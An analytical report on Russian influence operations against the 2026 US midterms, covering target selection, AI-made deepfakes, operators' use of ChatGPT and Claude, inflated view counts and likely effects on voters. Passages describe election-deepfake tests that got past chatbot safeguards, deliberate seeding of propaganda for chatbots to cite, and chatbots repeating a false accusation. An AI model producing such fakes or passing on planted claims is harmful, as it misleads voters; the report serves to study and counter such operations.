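Russia may be attacking Ukraine's supporters in both parties, attacking Democrats because a Democratic victory would help Ukraine, or attacking any candidate in a close race to spread distrust. Each strategy would produce a different list of targets.

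The targets do not appear to have been chosen simply for supporting Ukraine. They include no Republicans, although some Republicans voted for aid. Among the Democrats, Ossoff and Brown fit that explanation, but Cooper and Talarico had never voted on Ukraine in Congress, and many Democrats with long records on Ukraine are missing. If support for Ukraine were the reason, at least some of the videos would probably attack the candidates' position on the war, but the clip of Cooper that The Insider describes portrays him as wanting more immigrants.

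The Democrats on the list are not enough to show whether the operator chose targets for their party or for their support of Ukraine, because almost any Democrat counts as a supporter of Ukraine. When the House voted on its Ukraine bill in April 2024, all 210 Democrats who took part voted in favour, while Republicans voted 101 in favour and 112 against. An operator who attacked only Democrats would therefore hit many of the same people as one who attacked only supporters of Ukraine. Only Republicans who support Ukraine, or Democrats who opposed aid, can help distinguish the two explanations, so the lack of any mention of Susan Collins and Sullivan matters more than Ossoff's voting record.

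An operation against Democrats as a party would likely attack only Democrats, focus on seats that could change hands, and choose its targets with little regard for their views on Ukraine. The list closely matches this pattern, as do the celebrity clips, which mostly attacked the party as a whole.

Party control matters more to Ukraine in the House than in the Senate. *US Midterm Elections* (2026), an analysis of what the vote meant for Kyiv, explains that the leaders of the House majority can stop a Ukraine bill before members vote on its merits, either by keeping it off the agenda or through the Rules Committee, which decides how bills reach the floor. In the Senate, the harder task is gathering enough votes to end debate, which usually takes a coalition of both parties. A strategist in Moscow who had studied this would have put real effort into close House races. The strategist would also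 have had a reason to attack individual Senate Republicans who support Ukraine, because each one makes that coalition easier to build. The published target lists, however, are nearly all about the Senate and include no Republicans.

Russia may have focused its limited effort on the Senate because it thought the House was lost. The Insider reported in September that polls gave Democrats a strong chance of winning the House, while the Senate races were more competitive. Senate candidates are also better known than most House candidates, which makes it easier to produce videos about them. Either reason would explain the list of targets, and neither requires detailed knowledge of congressional procedure, which the people who make these clips may not have.

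A campaign meant only to spread distrust would have no reason to prefer one party. It would attack Jon Husted as readily as Brown in Ohio, and Paxton as readily as Talarico in Texas. If an operator had chosen a side at random in each of NV's nine races, the chance of picking the Democrat every time would be 1 in 512. This calculation is crude, since one operator probably made a single decision for the whole campaign rather than choosing separately in each race, but it rules out the idea that the operators attacked whoever was in a close race.

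Making people distrust the election could still have been one of the aims. The messages about voting machines didn't attack any candidate, and the researchers Bond spoke to expected the operations to turn to voting and ballot processing around election day. Such stories can also have a partisan slant, as Storm-1516's Bucks County ballot video did in 2024, so a Russian operator can try to hurt Democrats and make people doubt the count at the same time.

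The public evidence best fits an operation against Democrats in competitive Senate races, but it doesn't prove that Ukraine was the reason. Clemson's Darren Linvill told Bond that "the main issue for Russia is and has to be Ukraine", but he was reasoning from Russia's interests. Moscow could also prefer Republicans because it likes Trump's policy on sanctions, or because Democrats have been hostile to it since 2016. It would have chosen the same nine targets for any of these reasons.

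The lack of videos about the war is also weak evidence against Ukraine as the motive. Linvill said that reinforcing what people already believe is easier than persuading them, so the operators use stories that are already circulating. If their aim was to defeat a candidate who would vote for aid, an accusation of corruption might work better than an argument about aid. Bond also reported messages about Democrats turning away from Israel, another subject Americans were already arguing about.

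### The precedent of 2022

Matishak compared the lawmakers' remarks to a declassified assessment of foreign threats to the 2022 midterms, which American intelligence agencies released in December 2023. The agencies concluded that the Russian government and its proxies had tried to denigrate the Democratic Party and undermine confidence in the election, most likely to weaken American support for Ukraine.

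This combines parts of all three explanations. Democrats were the target, distrust was one of the aims, and Ukraine was the probable reason. It also shows how accounts of the 2026 roundtable can sound contradictory even when they describe the same conduct, since some reporters will focus on whom Russia attacked and others on why. "Russia attacks Democrats because of Ukraine" can easily turn into "Russia attacks politicians who support Ukraine", which would also include Republicans who support Ukraine.

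In the 2022 assessment, the agencies said the Chinese government had tacitly approved efforts to influence a handful of races involving members of both parties. The agencies were evidently willing to report targeting across party lines when they saw it, and they did not report it about Russia in 2022.

The Centre's claim has a better precedent in October 2024, when an American official described Moscow's efforts against pro-Ukraine congressional candidates without limiting them to Democrats. The classified report of 2026 may have repeated that judgement. If so, Himes was passing on a view the agencies had held for at least two years. But as Bond notes, officials have long said that Russia pursued this aim by favouring Trump and attacking Democrats. The agencies could have held both views in 2026 without seeing any new attack on a Republican.

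### What the classified report might contain

The agencies may have evidence that researchers can't obtain by watching social media. For example, a Russian official might have instructed a contractor to oppose anyone who votes for aid, and might have named Republicans whom the contractor never attacked. If the agencies have such a document, they could reasonably conclude that Russia opposed supporters in both parties, even though the public list contained only Democrats. This is the most likely way for the Centre's claim to be partly right.

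They may also have seen attacks that are not in the public record. Private messages, paid posts by American influencers and stories on small local websites are all harder to trace than Matryoshka's videos, and some would suit attacking a Republican from the right. Republican primary voters are unlikely to trust a clip with CNN's logo, so an operation aimed at them would probably look different from the ones Graphika and Clemson know well.

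Or the report may name no Republicans. The agencies may have written one general sentence about Russia's hostility to Ukraine's supporters, which Himes summarised as bipartisan. He had a reason to prefer that wording, because Republicans would find it harder to dismiss a threat to both parties as a Democratic complaint. Nothing suggests he invented it. But a general sentence about what Moscow wants would not support the Centre's statement that Russia ran a campaign to discredit Republican candidates.

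Rick Crawford, the Republican chairman of the House committee, was well placed to say which of these is closest to the truth. If the report described Russian attacks on Republicans, his spokesman could have complained that Warner left them out, a stronger charge of selective disclosure than the one about China. Summaries of the spokesman's statement don't mention this complaint. He may have held back because the details were secret, so this is only a small reason to doubt that the report named Republican victims.

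## What AI added to the campaign

Mark Warner said that, according to the classified report, Russia was using AI to spread stories faster and to target Americans more precisely. The published evidence from the midterms supports a more limited role for AI. Researchers have good evidence that Russian operators used AI to make some of the videos and voices. The operators probably also used it to write and translate, because other Russian operations did, but nobody has published proof from the midterm posts. There is little evidence that AI ran the accounts, and Warner's statement is almost the only evidence for more precise targeting.

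### Video, voices and images

In the midterm videos, AI mainly replaced people. In 2024, Storm-1516 hired an actor for its hit-and-run story about Kamala Harris. For its videos about James Talarico, it probably generated the witness entirely with AI, so there was no actor who had to be paid or could later confess. Matryoshka used less AI. It laid cloned celebrity voices over real footage, and some of its clips may have contained no AI.

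None of this took advanced technology. Russia-linked operators rely on tools sold on the open market and can't spend much on building their own, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Information Manipulation* (Hanhijärvi, 2026), a paper for Hybrid CoE, a Helsinki centre that studies hybrid threats.

American campaigns made better fakes than Storm-1516 did. Dale reported for CNN on a National Republican Senatorial Committee advertisement in which an AI-generated Talarico speaks to the camera for more than a minute. One expert called it "hyper-realistic", apart from a slight mismatch between sound and picture. The former student whose name Storm-1516 stole thought the Russian group's video was much less impressive.

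The companies that make these tools try to block election fakes, with mixed success. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes tests in which the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, asked popular chatbots for images supporting false election claims. The tests ran from February to August 2026, with a follow-up in October, and found significant flaws in the safeguards. An operator in Moscow would have had little trouble finding a tool to make such images.

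### How analysts decide that a clip is AI-made

The most reliable way to check a suspect video, which requires no AI, is to find the person in it and ask whether it is real, as in Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee* (2026). Finding the original footage works almost as well, because it shows exactly where the forger altered it. Both methods fail when the person is invented and the footage is entirely AI-generated.

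Analysts then look for flaws, such as lips out of sync with the words or a body that hardly moves. These signs become less useful every year. A clip with obvious flaws is probably fake, but one without them could be genuine or a well-made fake.

Detection software compares a clip with patterns learned from real and synthetic examples, and returns a score. The chance that the clip is fake also depends on how common fakes are among the clips tested, so a score of 99%, like those for the Talarico videos, does not mean a 99% chance that the clip is fake. Suppose a detector catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine videos. If it tests 400 videos, of which 20 are fake, it will flag 19 fakes and 19 genuine videos, so half its alarms will be false. Fact-checkers do better than this because they mostly test clips that already look suspicious.

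Detectors also miss some deceptive content. Software trained on last year's generators may not recognise this year's output, and a tool that examines only the picture will pass a Matryoshka clip that puts a cloned voice over real footage. A real video with a false caption contains nothing synthetic to detect. General-purpose chatbots are a poor substitute for detectors. In the Brennan Center's tests, most could not identify AI-made images, audio or video, even those they had created themselves.

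Evidence that an image or video was made with AI does not show that Russia made it, and confusing the two is the most common mistake in reading the midterm material. A week before the Talarico videos appeared, Lead Stories' *Image Is NOT Real Time-Stamped Surveillance Camera Footage From James Talarico's House* (2026) reported that another picture circulating about the candidate was AI-generated, but that finding does not identify who made it. Domestic fakes can be convincing. An article collected by the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, describes a caller who was incredulous at what Senator Jon Ossoff seemed to be saying in a deepfake made by the Collins campaign.

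### Writing and translation

Threat reports from AI companies are the best evidence of how Russian operators use chatbots, because the companies can see text as it is being written and outside researchers can't. The reports describe operators using chatbots for cheap help with office work.

In February 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reported that the company had banned ChatGPT accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian content network. The accounts drafted and translated posts for several platforms, according to Digital Watch's *AI misuse exposed as OpenAI details global disinformation and scam networks*. In August, the company banned another group, which promoted a fake think tank called the International Burke Institute, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026). These operators wrote their instructions in Russian, asked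 mostly for comments in English, and told ChatGPT to hide any signs in the language that they were Russian.

That instruction matters for attribution because translation mistakes have been among the better clues to Russian authorship, and operators who pass everything through a good chatbot will leave fewer of them. For example, an article on the Burke Institute's own website called a German government "the Svetofor coalition", using the Russian word for traffic light where an English writer would have said "traffic-light coalition". OpenAI's models had not produced that article.

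A third case, in October, involved Russian operations in Latin America. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reported that the operators used the chatbot mostly to write reports to their superiors and less often to make fake material. In some reports they took credit for events they had not caused. Clemson's Darren Linvill said they used AI to do less work, as other people do, but "in this case it helped get them caught".

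Anthropic has described similar use of its Claude chatbot. The company disabled accounts that used Claude to produce editorial content for Russian state media, including fabricated claims about Moldova's president before the country's 2025 elections, according to the Bloomberg article *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026).

None of these cases involves Matryoshka's or Storm-1516's attacks on midterm candidates. This is only weak evidence that those networks avoided chatbots, because each company can see only how its own products are used, and none can see what an operator does with an open model on a private computer. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) described a Russian operation that made its videos with other companies' tools, and StopFake, a Ukrainian fact-checking site, notes that Russian-linked operators have also used the Chinese model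 DeepSeek.

### Accounts that pass for Americans

Gordon makes the boldest claim about this use, that most Kremlin bots are now AI chatbots loaded with Russian talking points and that Russia creates them by the thousand. If that were true of the midterm campaign, researchers should have found accounts that argued with people, answered questions and built a personality over weeks.

The accounts they did find were much simpler, and ordinary automation can run them. Most of Matryoshka's accounts publish or promote one item and then stop, and the account that posted the Talarico videos was apparently inactive for a month beforehand.

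The nearest Russian example comes from the Burke Institute case. One operator used ChatGPT to make the profile picture for "American Observer", a Telegram channel that posed as an American outlet, and repeatedly asked for summaries of the channel's activity in Russian. The channel's description included the phrase "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy", which suggests that nobody used ChatGPT to check the English. OpenAI does not connect the channel to any candidate.

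In a more ambitious campaign, Iranian operators invented seven journalists, used ChatGPT to polish their articles and pitches, and placed almost 100 pieces with small outlets around the world. Most of the pieces were about the war between the United States and Iran, and some were about American politics. Linvill thought an Iranian operation would have struggled much more to write publishable English a few years earlier. Russian operators could do the same, and their skill at inventing witnesses suggests they would do it well, but nobody has shown that they did so in the midterms.

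AI could also improve crude bots by rewording their posts. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* (2025) starts from the "illusory truth effect", people's tendency to find a claim more believable after hearing it repeatedly. Operators have long exploited this by having many accounts paste the same message, but identical wording makes the accounts easy to link. A language model can write a different version for each account. Matryoshka's operators do not seem to have varied their hashtags, which Graphika and others used to group the September posts.

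### Choosing whom to reach

"Targeting" can mean choosing whom to attack or choosing who will see the attack. Russia clearly did the first. One of Drozdiak's sources, a person familiar with US intelligence, said before the roundtable that Russian actors were trying to discredit individual lawmakers who had supported Ukraine. News coverage and voting records are enough to identify those lawmakers without AI. Warner's claim was about the second kind of targeting, reaching particular Americans with the stories most likely to sway them.

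Warner had been more cautious shortly before. In Drozdiak's article of 15 October, he said that AI tools "can help" foreign actors plan operations and identify audiences. The same article reported concern that adversaries might use AI to plan campaigns against the midterms, but added that it wasn't clear they were doing so. Within a week, accounts of the roundtable reported him as saying that Moscow was already using AI to target Americans. The classified report reached Congress in between, so Warner may have read a new finding. Alternatively, he or the reporters may have turned a general worry into a statement of fact.

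The lawmakers' other remarks don't fit well with precise targeting, since Jim Himes had contrasted China's targeted efforts with Russia's habit of trying everything. Hanhijärvi similarly found that China's domestic AI already lets its operators gather data and personalise content for individual users, while Russia's ambitions exceed its means. But her research ended in September 2025, and an operator doesn't need a national AI industry to ask a commercial chatbot which voters in Ohio might care about a given accusation.

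Even the Chinese evidence consists partly of marketing claims. In leaked documents, the Chinese company GoLaxy claims that it uses AI to profile people and tailor messages to them. In *Cheap Tricks*, a Graphika study from November 2025, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) wrote that they had yet to see compelling evidence of a large campaign that worked this way.

AI can help an operator match stories to people, but the operator still needs a channel that reaches mainly those people, such as paid advertisements or private messages. Matryoshka distributed its videos broadly, posting them on open feeds under shared hashtags and tagging newsrooms. The operators published all their accusations, from antisemitism to hormone therapy, in the same place rather than directing each one at different voters.

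The Talarico videos appeared just after early voting began in Texas, and according to Shalev they reached a large right-wing audience through one sympathetic account. A campaign manager could plan both the timing and the distribution without AI.

DC Weekly, a Russian-run site that posed as an American news outlet, is the best-documented example of AI making editorial choices for Russian propagandists. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) found that the site's operators had a language model score news stories for importance, presumably to decide which to rewrite. One Fox News article about alleged abuses by the US tax agency received 75. There is no sign that the model also chose which readers to target.

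The weak form of Warner's claim is that somebody in Russia asked a chatbot for advice about audiences. That is quite likely true, but almost impossible for outsiders to check. The strong form would leave traces, such as different versions of one story reaching different groups of voters, but the published studies of the midterm videos describe none. If the agencies relied on an operator's internal reports, they would also have to allow for exaggeration, because the operators in Latin America overstated their results to their superiors.

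### Output before and after AI

The study of DC Weekly provides the best measurement of what AI did for a Russian operation. The site published more than a dozen invented stories, largely about Ukrainian corruption, and surrounded them with ordinary news to look real. It seems to have been part of the activity Microsoft later named Storm-1516.

Until September 2023 the operators copied articles almost word for word, mainly from the right-wing site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT. On 20 September they began rewriting stories with OpenAI's GPT-3. Wack and colleagues could identify the exact date because the operators accidentally published some of the model's notes, including a note that an article favoured Republicans and Trump. They could then compare articles from before and after the switch, using 22,889 articles from April to November 2023.

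After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day. Output had dropped sharply in the two months before the switch, so the researchers used the busier period before that drop as their baseline, which makes the figure more conservative. They couldn't rule out other changes at the same time, such as in the number of staff. The Hamas attack on Israel came 17 days after the switch and may have supplied more news to rewrite.

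The articles also covered a wider mix of subjects. The researchers sorted each article's text into 28 topics and calculated its entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of the article devoted to topic i. An article about one topic scores zero, and the score rises as the text spreads across more topics. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, an increase of about 55%, though the researchers describe it as almost double. Because the score measures the mix within each article, the rise is only indirect evidence that the site as a whole broadened. In a separate test, the researchers found much more about guns and crime, even after allowing for coverage of Ukraine and Israel.

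In a survey of 880 American adults, the AI-assisted articles were about as persuasive as the earlier ones. Professional partisan writers wrote most of the earlier articles, so this was a fairly high standard of comparison. The models available in 2026 write far better than GPT-3, which was used for the AI-assisted articles.

DC Weekly already published many articles by copying and pasting, which costs even less than prompting a model. AI reworded the articles so that a search engine could no longer trace them to their sources. It also let the site use material it could not use before, by translating Russian state media into English and rewriting mainstream reports in the cynical tone the operators wanted. The researchers had no information about the operators' costs, so claims that AI made the propaganda cheaper are inferred from the larger output.

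Researchers at Reset Tech, a London non-profit, and CheckFirst found that the Matryoshka network produced 587 separate items in eight months, or about 73 a month, most of them with the help of AI. According to Reader Supported News' *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools*, the researchers attributed a substantial increase in output to free consumer tools. The operators often made several items about the same story, so the number of stories grew less than the number of items.

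Before generative AI, this kind of output took a large staff. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* puts the Internet Research Agency's team at 400 people. The agency published almost 1,000 items a week at its height around the 2016 election. DC Weekly averaged about 650 articles a week over the eight months of the study. The comparison is rough because the agency's staff wrote their own material and ran hundreds of pages and accounts, and nobody knows how many people worked on DC Weekly.

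The EU's figures for 2025 are less useful for judging what AI added, although the Centre presented them as a sign that Russia was using AI to expand its operations, according to Kohanets. The Odessa Journal, apparently summarising the same EU report, says that 88% of cases were on X and that analysts could not identify who was responsible for 65%. Both figures would look the same if people had made everything by hand, because they describe where the activity was and how well it was hidden.

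### Old methods and small audiences

Sceptics have a strong case that AI changed less than the headlines suggest. Staged witnesses, fake news sites and bot networks all predate generative AI. In September 2024, US intelligence officials said foreign AI-made content might reach voters through prominent figures, fake accounts, websites posing as news outlets and supposed leaks (Michigan Public, 2024). Russia had used all of these for years.

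More content also doesn't bring more readers. A year after ChatGPT's launch, CyberScoop was already asking whether AI-made propaganda reached anyone. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy reviewed nine operations, including Matryoshka, and found that AI had made them faster and larger, but their quality stayed low and their organic audiences small. One Russian network, CopyCop, set up more than 200 websites in 2025, some of which carried nearly identical headlines or leftover instructions to the AI. OpenAI's Michael Flossman said the company saw "incremental efficiency gains, not new capabilities" in the cases in its October 2025 report, according to WPTV. In the Rybar case, Digital Watch reports, impact depended more on the accounts' reach and coordination.

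DC Weekly's output more than doubled with AI without becoming less persuasive, so using AI does not inevitably lower quality. Graphika could also study only the operations that researchers had caught, and careless operators are easier to catch. But researchers gave the survey participants the articles to read, so the DC Weekly study does not address the sceptics' main point, that reaching an audience is the hard part.

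View counts are weaker evidence that AI helped the campaign. The company NewsGuard counted 274 million views for 34 false claims that Storm-1516 had aimed at France and Germany since January 2025, according to StopFake. That is a large audience even if bots generated a good share of the views, but the network was already reaching large audiences with hired actors and friendly influencers.

AI has begun to distribute stories as well as make them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, by Jessica Brandt, a former director of the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, describes a test by NewsGuard, which asked several chatbots about the Talarico story the morning after the videos appeared. Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false accusation, and AI Overview cited pages that didn't mention it.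 Few reliable articles existed yet, so the chatbots had little to draw on besides the Russian version. Google and Microsoft had announced safeguards for the midterms the month before.

Brandt doubts that Storm-1516 planned this, and thinks the group may simply have benefited. But Drozdiak reports that research by CASM Technology, published by the think tank Demos in July 2026, found other Russian actors deliberately aiming material at chatbots. They got the chatbots to cite a propaganda group's falsehoods as legitimate in nearly 500 of 3,000 queries. About half of American adults now use chatbots, and a reader who distrusts an anonymous account on X may well believe the same claim when Google repeats it. False claims in chatbot answers may therefore turn out to matter more than better deepfakes.

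## How many voters saw the videos, and whether they mattered

Matryoshka's celebrity clips had high view counts, but probably few real people watched them. Storm-1516's videos about James Talarico very likely reached more people, because popular accounts on X shared them. Nobody has shown that either set of videos changed the vote, and Talarico won.

### 200,000 views in an hour

On 16 October, Bloomberg published an analysis of how Russian bots' posts on X gained their views. According to Meduza's summary, the posts got tens or hundreds of thousands of views each. A clip could reach 200,000 views in its first hour and then gain no more. The posts drew almost no likes or reposts.

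At that rate, a clip gained about 56 views every second. Matryoshka's throwaway accounts have no large following, so a post can only spread if other people share it or X's software recommends it. Either way, views normally build up and then tail off as people in different places come online, and some viewers like the post or reply to it. By contrast, a seller of views delivers the number the customer ordered and then stops, and a program that loads a post leaves no likes unless the customer pays for those too.

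Inflated views are the simplest explanation for both the abrupt stop and the lack of reaction. X may have caused the stop by limiting some posts' visibility, and most people who scroll past a video don't react to it. But a limit imposed after an hour wouldn't explain why almost none of the first 200,000 viewers responded.

Even a genuine view count on X overstates a video's audience. X counts a view when a post appears on a user's screen, whether or not that person plays the video, and it can count the same person more than once. The count for a Matryoshka clip is therefore an upper limit on how many people saw it, and the real number may be tiny.

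Gordon explains the inflated view counts as an attempt to make the stories look more popular than they were. Someone who sees a clip with 200,000 views may assume that many others took it seriously, but automated views don't themselves bring real people to the clip. The operators may have hoped that high counts would lead X's software to recommend the posts, but the lack of likes suggests that this brought few real viewers.

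High counts could also have impressed journalists, who often use them to decide whether a fake is worth debunking. That would suit a network that asks newsrooms to check its stories. The operators may have wanted to impress whoever pays them, as the Russian operators in Latin America did, but no internal report about the midterm clips has become public.

### The audience for the Talarico videos

Bond's account of how the Talarico videos spread suggests that some of the most popular post's 1.3 million views came from people, although bots came first.

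The account that posted the videos on 20 October had few followers. Its profile placed it in the United States, but X had publicly noted that it might be using a proxy, which can hide a user's location. The 15 accounts that first shared the post were flagged as bots by Darren Linvill. About 12 hours later, three accounts with large followings posted one of the videos themselves. Researchers said all three had spread Storm-1516's stories before, and one had solicited paid partnerships on X. Other accounts then reshared these posts in replies to politicians and journalists.

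The three large accounts are the best evidence of a real audience, because they could show the video to their existing followers. The view counts also seem to have kept rising. Alethea counted about 857,000 views for one of the videos in its first 24 hours. If Meduza's later figure of 1.3 million refers to the same item, its views rose by about half after the first day, whereas the Matryoshka clips stopped gaining views after an hour. The comparison is uncertain because Alethea counted views of a video and Meduza gave a figure for a post. The continued rise could also have come from an operator buying views in instalments.

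Likes and reposts would be a better test, but neither Bond nor Meduza gives them for the most-viewed post. MPR News reported hundreds of shares for some later copies, but that doesn't show how many real people shared them. The 1.3 million views were probably a mix of real and automated ones, and only X could establish the proportions.

Many of the real viewers could not have voted in the Texas race. About one American in 11 lives in Texas. If the 1.3 million views had come from 1.3 million different Americans spread evenly across the country, about 120,000 of them would have been Texans, including children and people who never vote. More than eight million people voted in Texas in each of the 2018 and 2022 midterms. The number of Texan viewers could be higher, since Texans had more reason to be interested, or much lower, since some views came from bots, foreigners and people who had already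 seen the post.

The story spread through accounts that regularly attack Democrats, and people who follow such accounts are unlikely to be undecided about a Democratic Senate candidate. The video was more likely to confirm what they thought of Talarico, or give them another reason to vote, than to change their choice.

The main posts did not stay up long. By late on 21 October, X had suspended the original account and one of the three large accounts, and the other two had removed their posts.

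NewsGuard tracked false claims about the midterms, including those with no known Russian connection. By 19 October, the day before the Talarico videos appeared, it had recorded 382 appearances of 27 claims on 12 platforms, according to EconoTimes' *X Accounted for 55% of Tracked Midterm False-Claim Appearances, NewsGuard Says* (2026). X accounted for 55% of the appearances, and 14 of the claims began there. NewsGuard also found that 93.1% of false midterm claims had no Community Note, a correction that X's users write and the site attaches to a post. These figures support the researchers' focus on X, but they don't measure how many people saw each appearance.

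### The 13,000 accounts X removed

In mid-October, X suspended more than 13,000 accounts that it linked to influence campaigns by Russia, China and Iran. *X suspends 13,000 accounts linked to alleged foreign influence operations* (Sunil, 2026) reported that the company also outlined its safety measures for the election. InternetUA's report on the suspensions gives no separate number for Russia.

The Russian share could therefore be anything from a small fraction to most of the total. China may well have run many of the accounts. X had already taken down a network of Chinese bots in August, and at the end of October ABC News' *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X* (2026) reported that another Chinese operation was still active there.

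The number of accounts is also a poor guide to how many people see their posts. Matryoshka can use up hundreds of accounts on posts that hardly anyone sees. Storm-1516 used one new account, 15 bots and three popular accounts to get more views than the clips Bloomberg described. The new account existed when X announced the suspensions but had not yet posted, so X had little to detect.

Outsiders have become less able to check such announcements. Renée DiResta helped run the Election Integrity Partnership, a project begun by the Stanford Internet Observatory that studied false claims about the 2020 vote. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again*, DiResta (2026) used the August takedown to argue that the United States had dismantled much of its capacity to counter disinformation. X's figure of 13,000 shows that foreign operators were active, but outsiders need a breakdown by country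 and audience to judge how much the Russian activity mattered.

### Smaller than before, or everywhere at once

According to NV, US officials told The New York Times in September that the Russian campaign looked less extensive and less coordinated than some earlier ones. A month later, Jim Himes described a large-scale digital operation, according to InternetUA's summary.

The two descriptions conflict less than they seem to, because a campaign can cover more subjects than earlier ones and still produce less material. Himes was mainly describing variety, and a small team with a chatbot can cover many subjects. The officials were comparing the campaign with earlier ones, possibly including the one in 2016, when the Internet Research Agency alone employed hundreds of people.

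The campaign may also have grown between the two statements. The officials spoke a month before Storm-1516 released the Talarico videos, and Bond wrote on 23 October that Russia was stepping up its efforts. The officials may instead have underestimated the campaign, because the administration had cut the offices that looked for such operations.

Neither side gave figures for posts, accounts or spending. The officials' judgement is more useful on size because it at least makes a comparison. Even if the effort was broad, as Himes said, it may not have been bigger than before or reached more voters.

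Earlier campaigns show that effort doesn't reliably bring an audience. Before the 2022 midterms, Graphika studied Russian operators who drew political cartoons, almost certainly hoping they would go viral. Some of their earlier cartoons had attracted significant engagement from real online communities, but the ones about the midterms had achieved only "minimal traction online" by the time Graphika published its findings.

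### What the results can and can't show

Talarico beat Ken Paxton on 3 November to become the first Democrat elected to the Senate from Texas since 1988, according to *Talarico flips Texas Senate seat in historic Democratic breakthrough* (Cobler, 2026). *What James Talarico's political shockwave means for Texas* (Ardary, 2026) described his victory as part of "a major string of victories for Democrats".

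If Russia wanted to keep Talarico out of the Senate, it failed. The videos may still have affected the vote. He might have won by more without them, or they might have helped him by angering his supporters or discrediting true criticism along with the false. Measuring the effect would require knowing how many votes he would have received if Storm-1516 had never posted, which can't be determined from the result.

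An effect could easily go unnoticed. If 120,000 Texans saw the accusation and 1% of them switched from Talarico to Paxton, those 1,200 people would reduce Talarico's lead by 2,400 votes, because each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other. In an election with eight million voters, that is 0.03 percentage points. With five times as many Texan viewers, it would be 0.15 points, still far too small for a poll to detect. The 1% is an assumption, but for the videos to decide a race, the election would probably have to be nearly tied, the audience in the state much larger, or the lie unusually persuasive.

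A defeat would have been equally hard to interpret. Matryoshka's operators chose competitive seats, and some candidates in competitive seats lose without foreign involvement. Comparing the targets with other Democrats wouldn't solve the problem, because the targets were in harder races. In Texas, the videos also competed with what Cobler's article describes as the country's most expensive Senate campaigns, and with false stories from Paxton's own supporters.

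No official or researcher appears to have published an estimate of the videos' effect since the vote. An intelligence assessment may not include one either. In their January 2017 report on the 2016 election, the US intelligence agencies described what Russia had done but declined to judge whether it had affected the outcome, because they do not analyse American public opinion. An assessment could also take more than a year to appear, as the one on the 2022 midterms became public 13 months after the vote.

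Before the election, Alethea's founder, Lisa Kaplan, was cautious about the effect. She compared Russia to a "dark money PAC", an American political group that spends money on campaigns without revealing its donors. She said that everyone knows such a group will advertise, but that it isn't yet clear whether the advertisements influence people.

Kaplan also thought that posts in the final stretch were meant less to change opinions than to provoke anger or fear and so affect turnout. A study that measures only whether viewers changed their minds about a candidate would miss an effect on turnout. An accusation against Talarico can help Paxton by bringing out a Paxton supporter who already disliked Talarico. But it can also bring out Talarico's supporters, and there is no published evidence of either effect in 2026.

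### The 2016 Twitter study

The most direct research on whether a Russian campaign changed American votes concerns Twitter (now X) in 2016. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter in the 2016 US election* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, Nature Communications, 2023) draws on repeated surveys of nearly 1,500 American users during the election campaign. With permission, the researchers linked each user's answers to their Twitter feed, so the team could compare users who had many posts from Russian accounts in their feeds with users who had few or none.

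One percent of the users accounted for 70% of the exposures. The Russian posts mostly reached people who strongly identified as Republicans and were already the least likely to vote for Hillary Clinton. In the last month of the 2016 campaign, the average user's feed contained about four posts a day from Russian accounts, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure to the Russian accounts and changes in people's political attitudes, polarisation or voting. Their study was observational, so they could not rule out every other difference between people with more and less exposure. Their sample of 1,500 people was also too small to rule out an effect of a few votes in ten thousand, which could matter in a very close state. They did not study Facebook, or the emails that Russian intelligence officers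 stole from Democrats and released, which dominated the news for days at a time.

The 2026 campaign could be less effective than the Internet Research Agency's, whose accounts posed as ordinary Americans for months and built up followers, while Matryoshka's accounts mostly post once. It could also be more effective, because an accusation of sexual assault is more damaging than most of what the agency posted, if people believe it. The finding about who saw the agency's posts probably applies best to 2026, since the large accounts that carried the Talarico videos also appealed mainly to people who opposed him. A few heavy users may also have accounted for many of the views.

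### Experiments with AI persuasion

Two large studies from 2025 tested whether conversations with a chatbot can sway voters. They are often cited as proof that AI can do so, but a chatbot conversation is very different from a fake news clip.

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, Nature, 2025) describes an experiment that randomly assigned about 2,300 Americans to talk with an AI model arguing for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect that earlier studies had found for political advertisements. The pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards Trump. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, the models moved opposing voters by around 10 points. The models persuaded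 people mainly by offering relevant factual claims and evidence, some of which were wrong.

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, Science, 2025) tested how well 19 AI models persuaded nearly 77,000 people in the United Kingdom on more than 700 political issues. The most persuasive models tended to be the least accurate. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than one percentage point to their persuasive effect on average. If that holds for other formats, the precise targeting Mark Warner described may help Russia less than it sounds, at least when it means rewriting a message for each person. Finding the few undecided people and reaching only them could still be valuable.

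In both studies, participants had agreed to discuss politics and gave the chatbot their attention for several minutes. The chatbot could respond to each person's reasons for their views. Someone who scrolls past a fake CNN report has made no such commitment, and the clip can't answer objections. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation was between 41% and 52% more persuasive than a written message of about 200 words from the same model, which suggests how much these differences matter.

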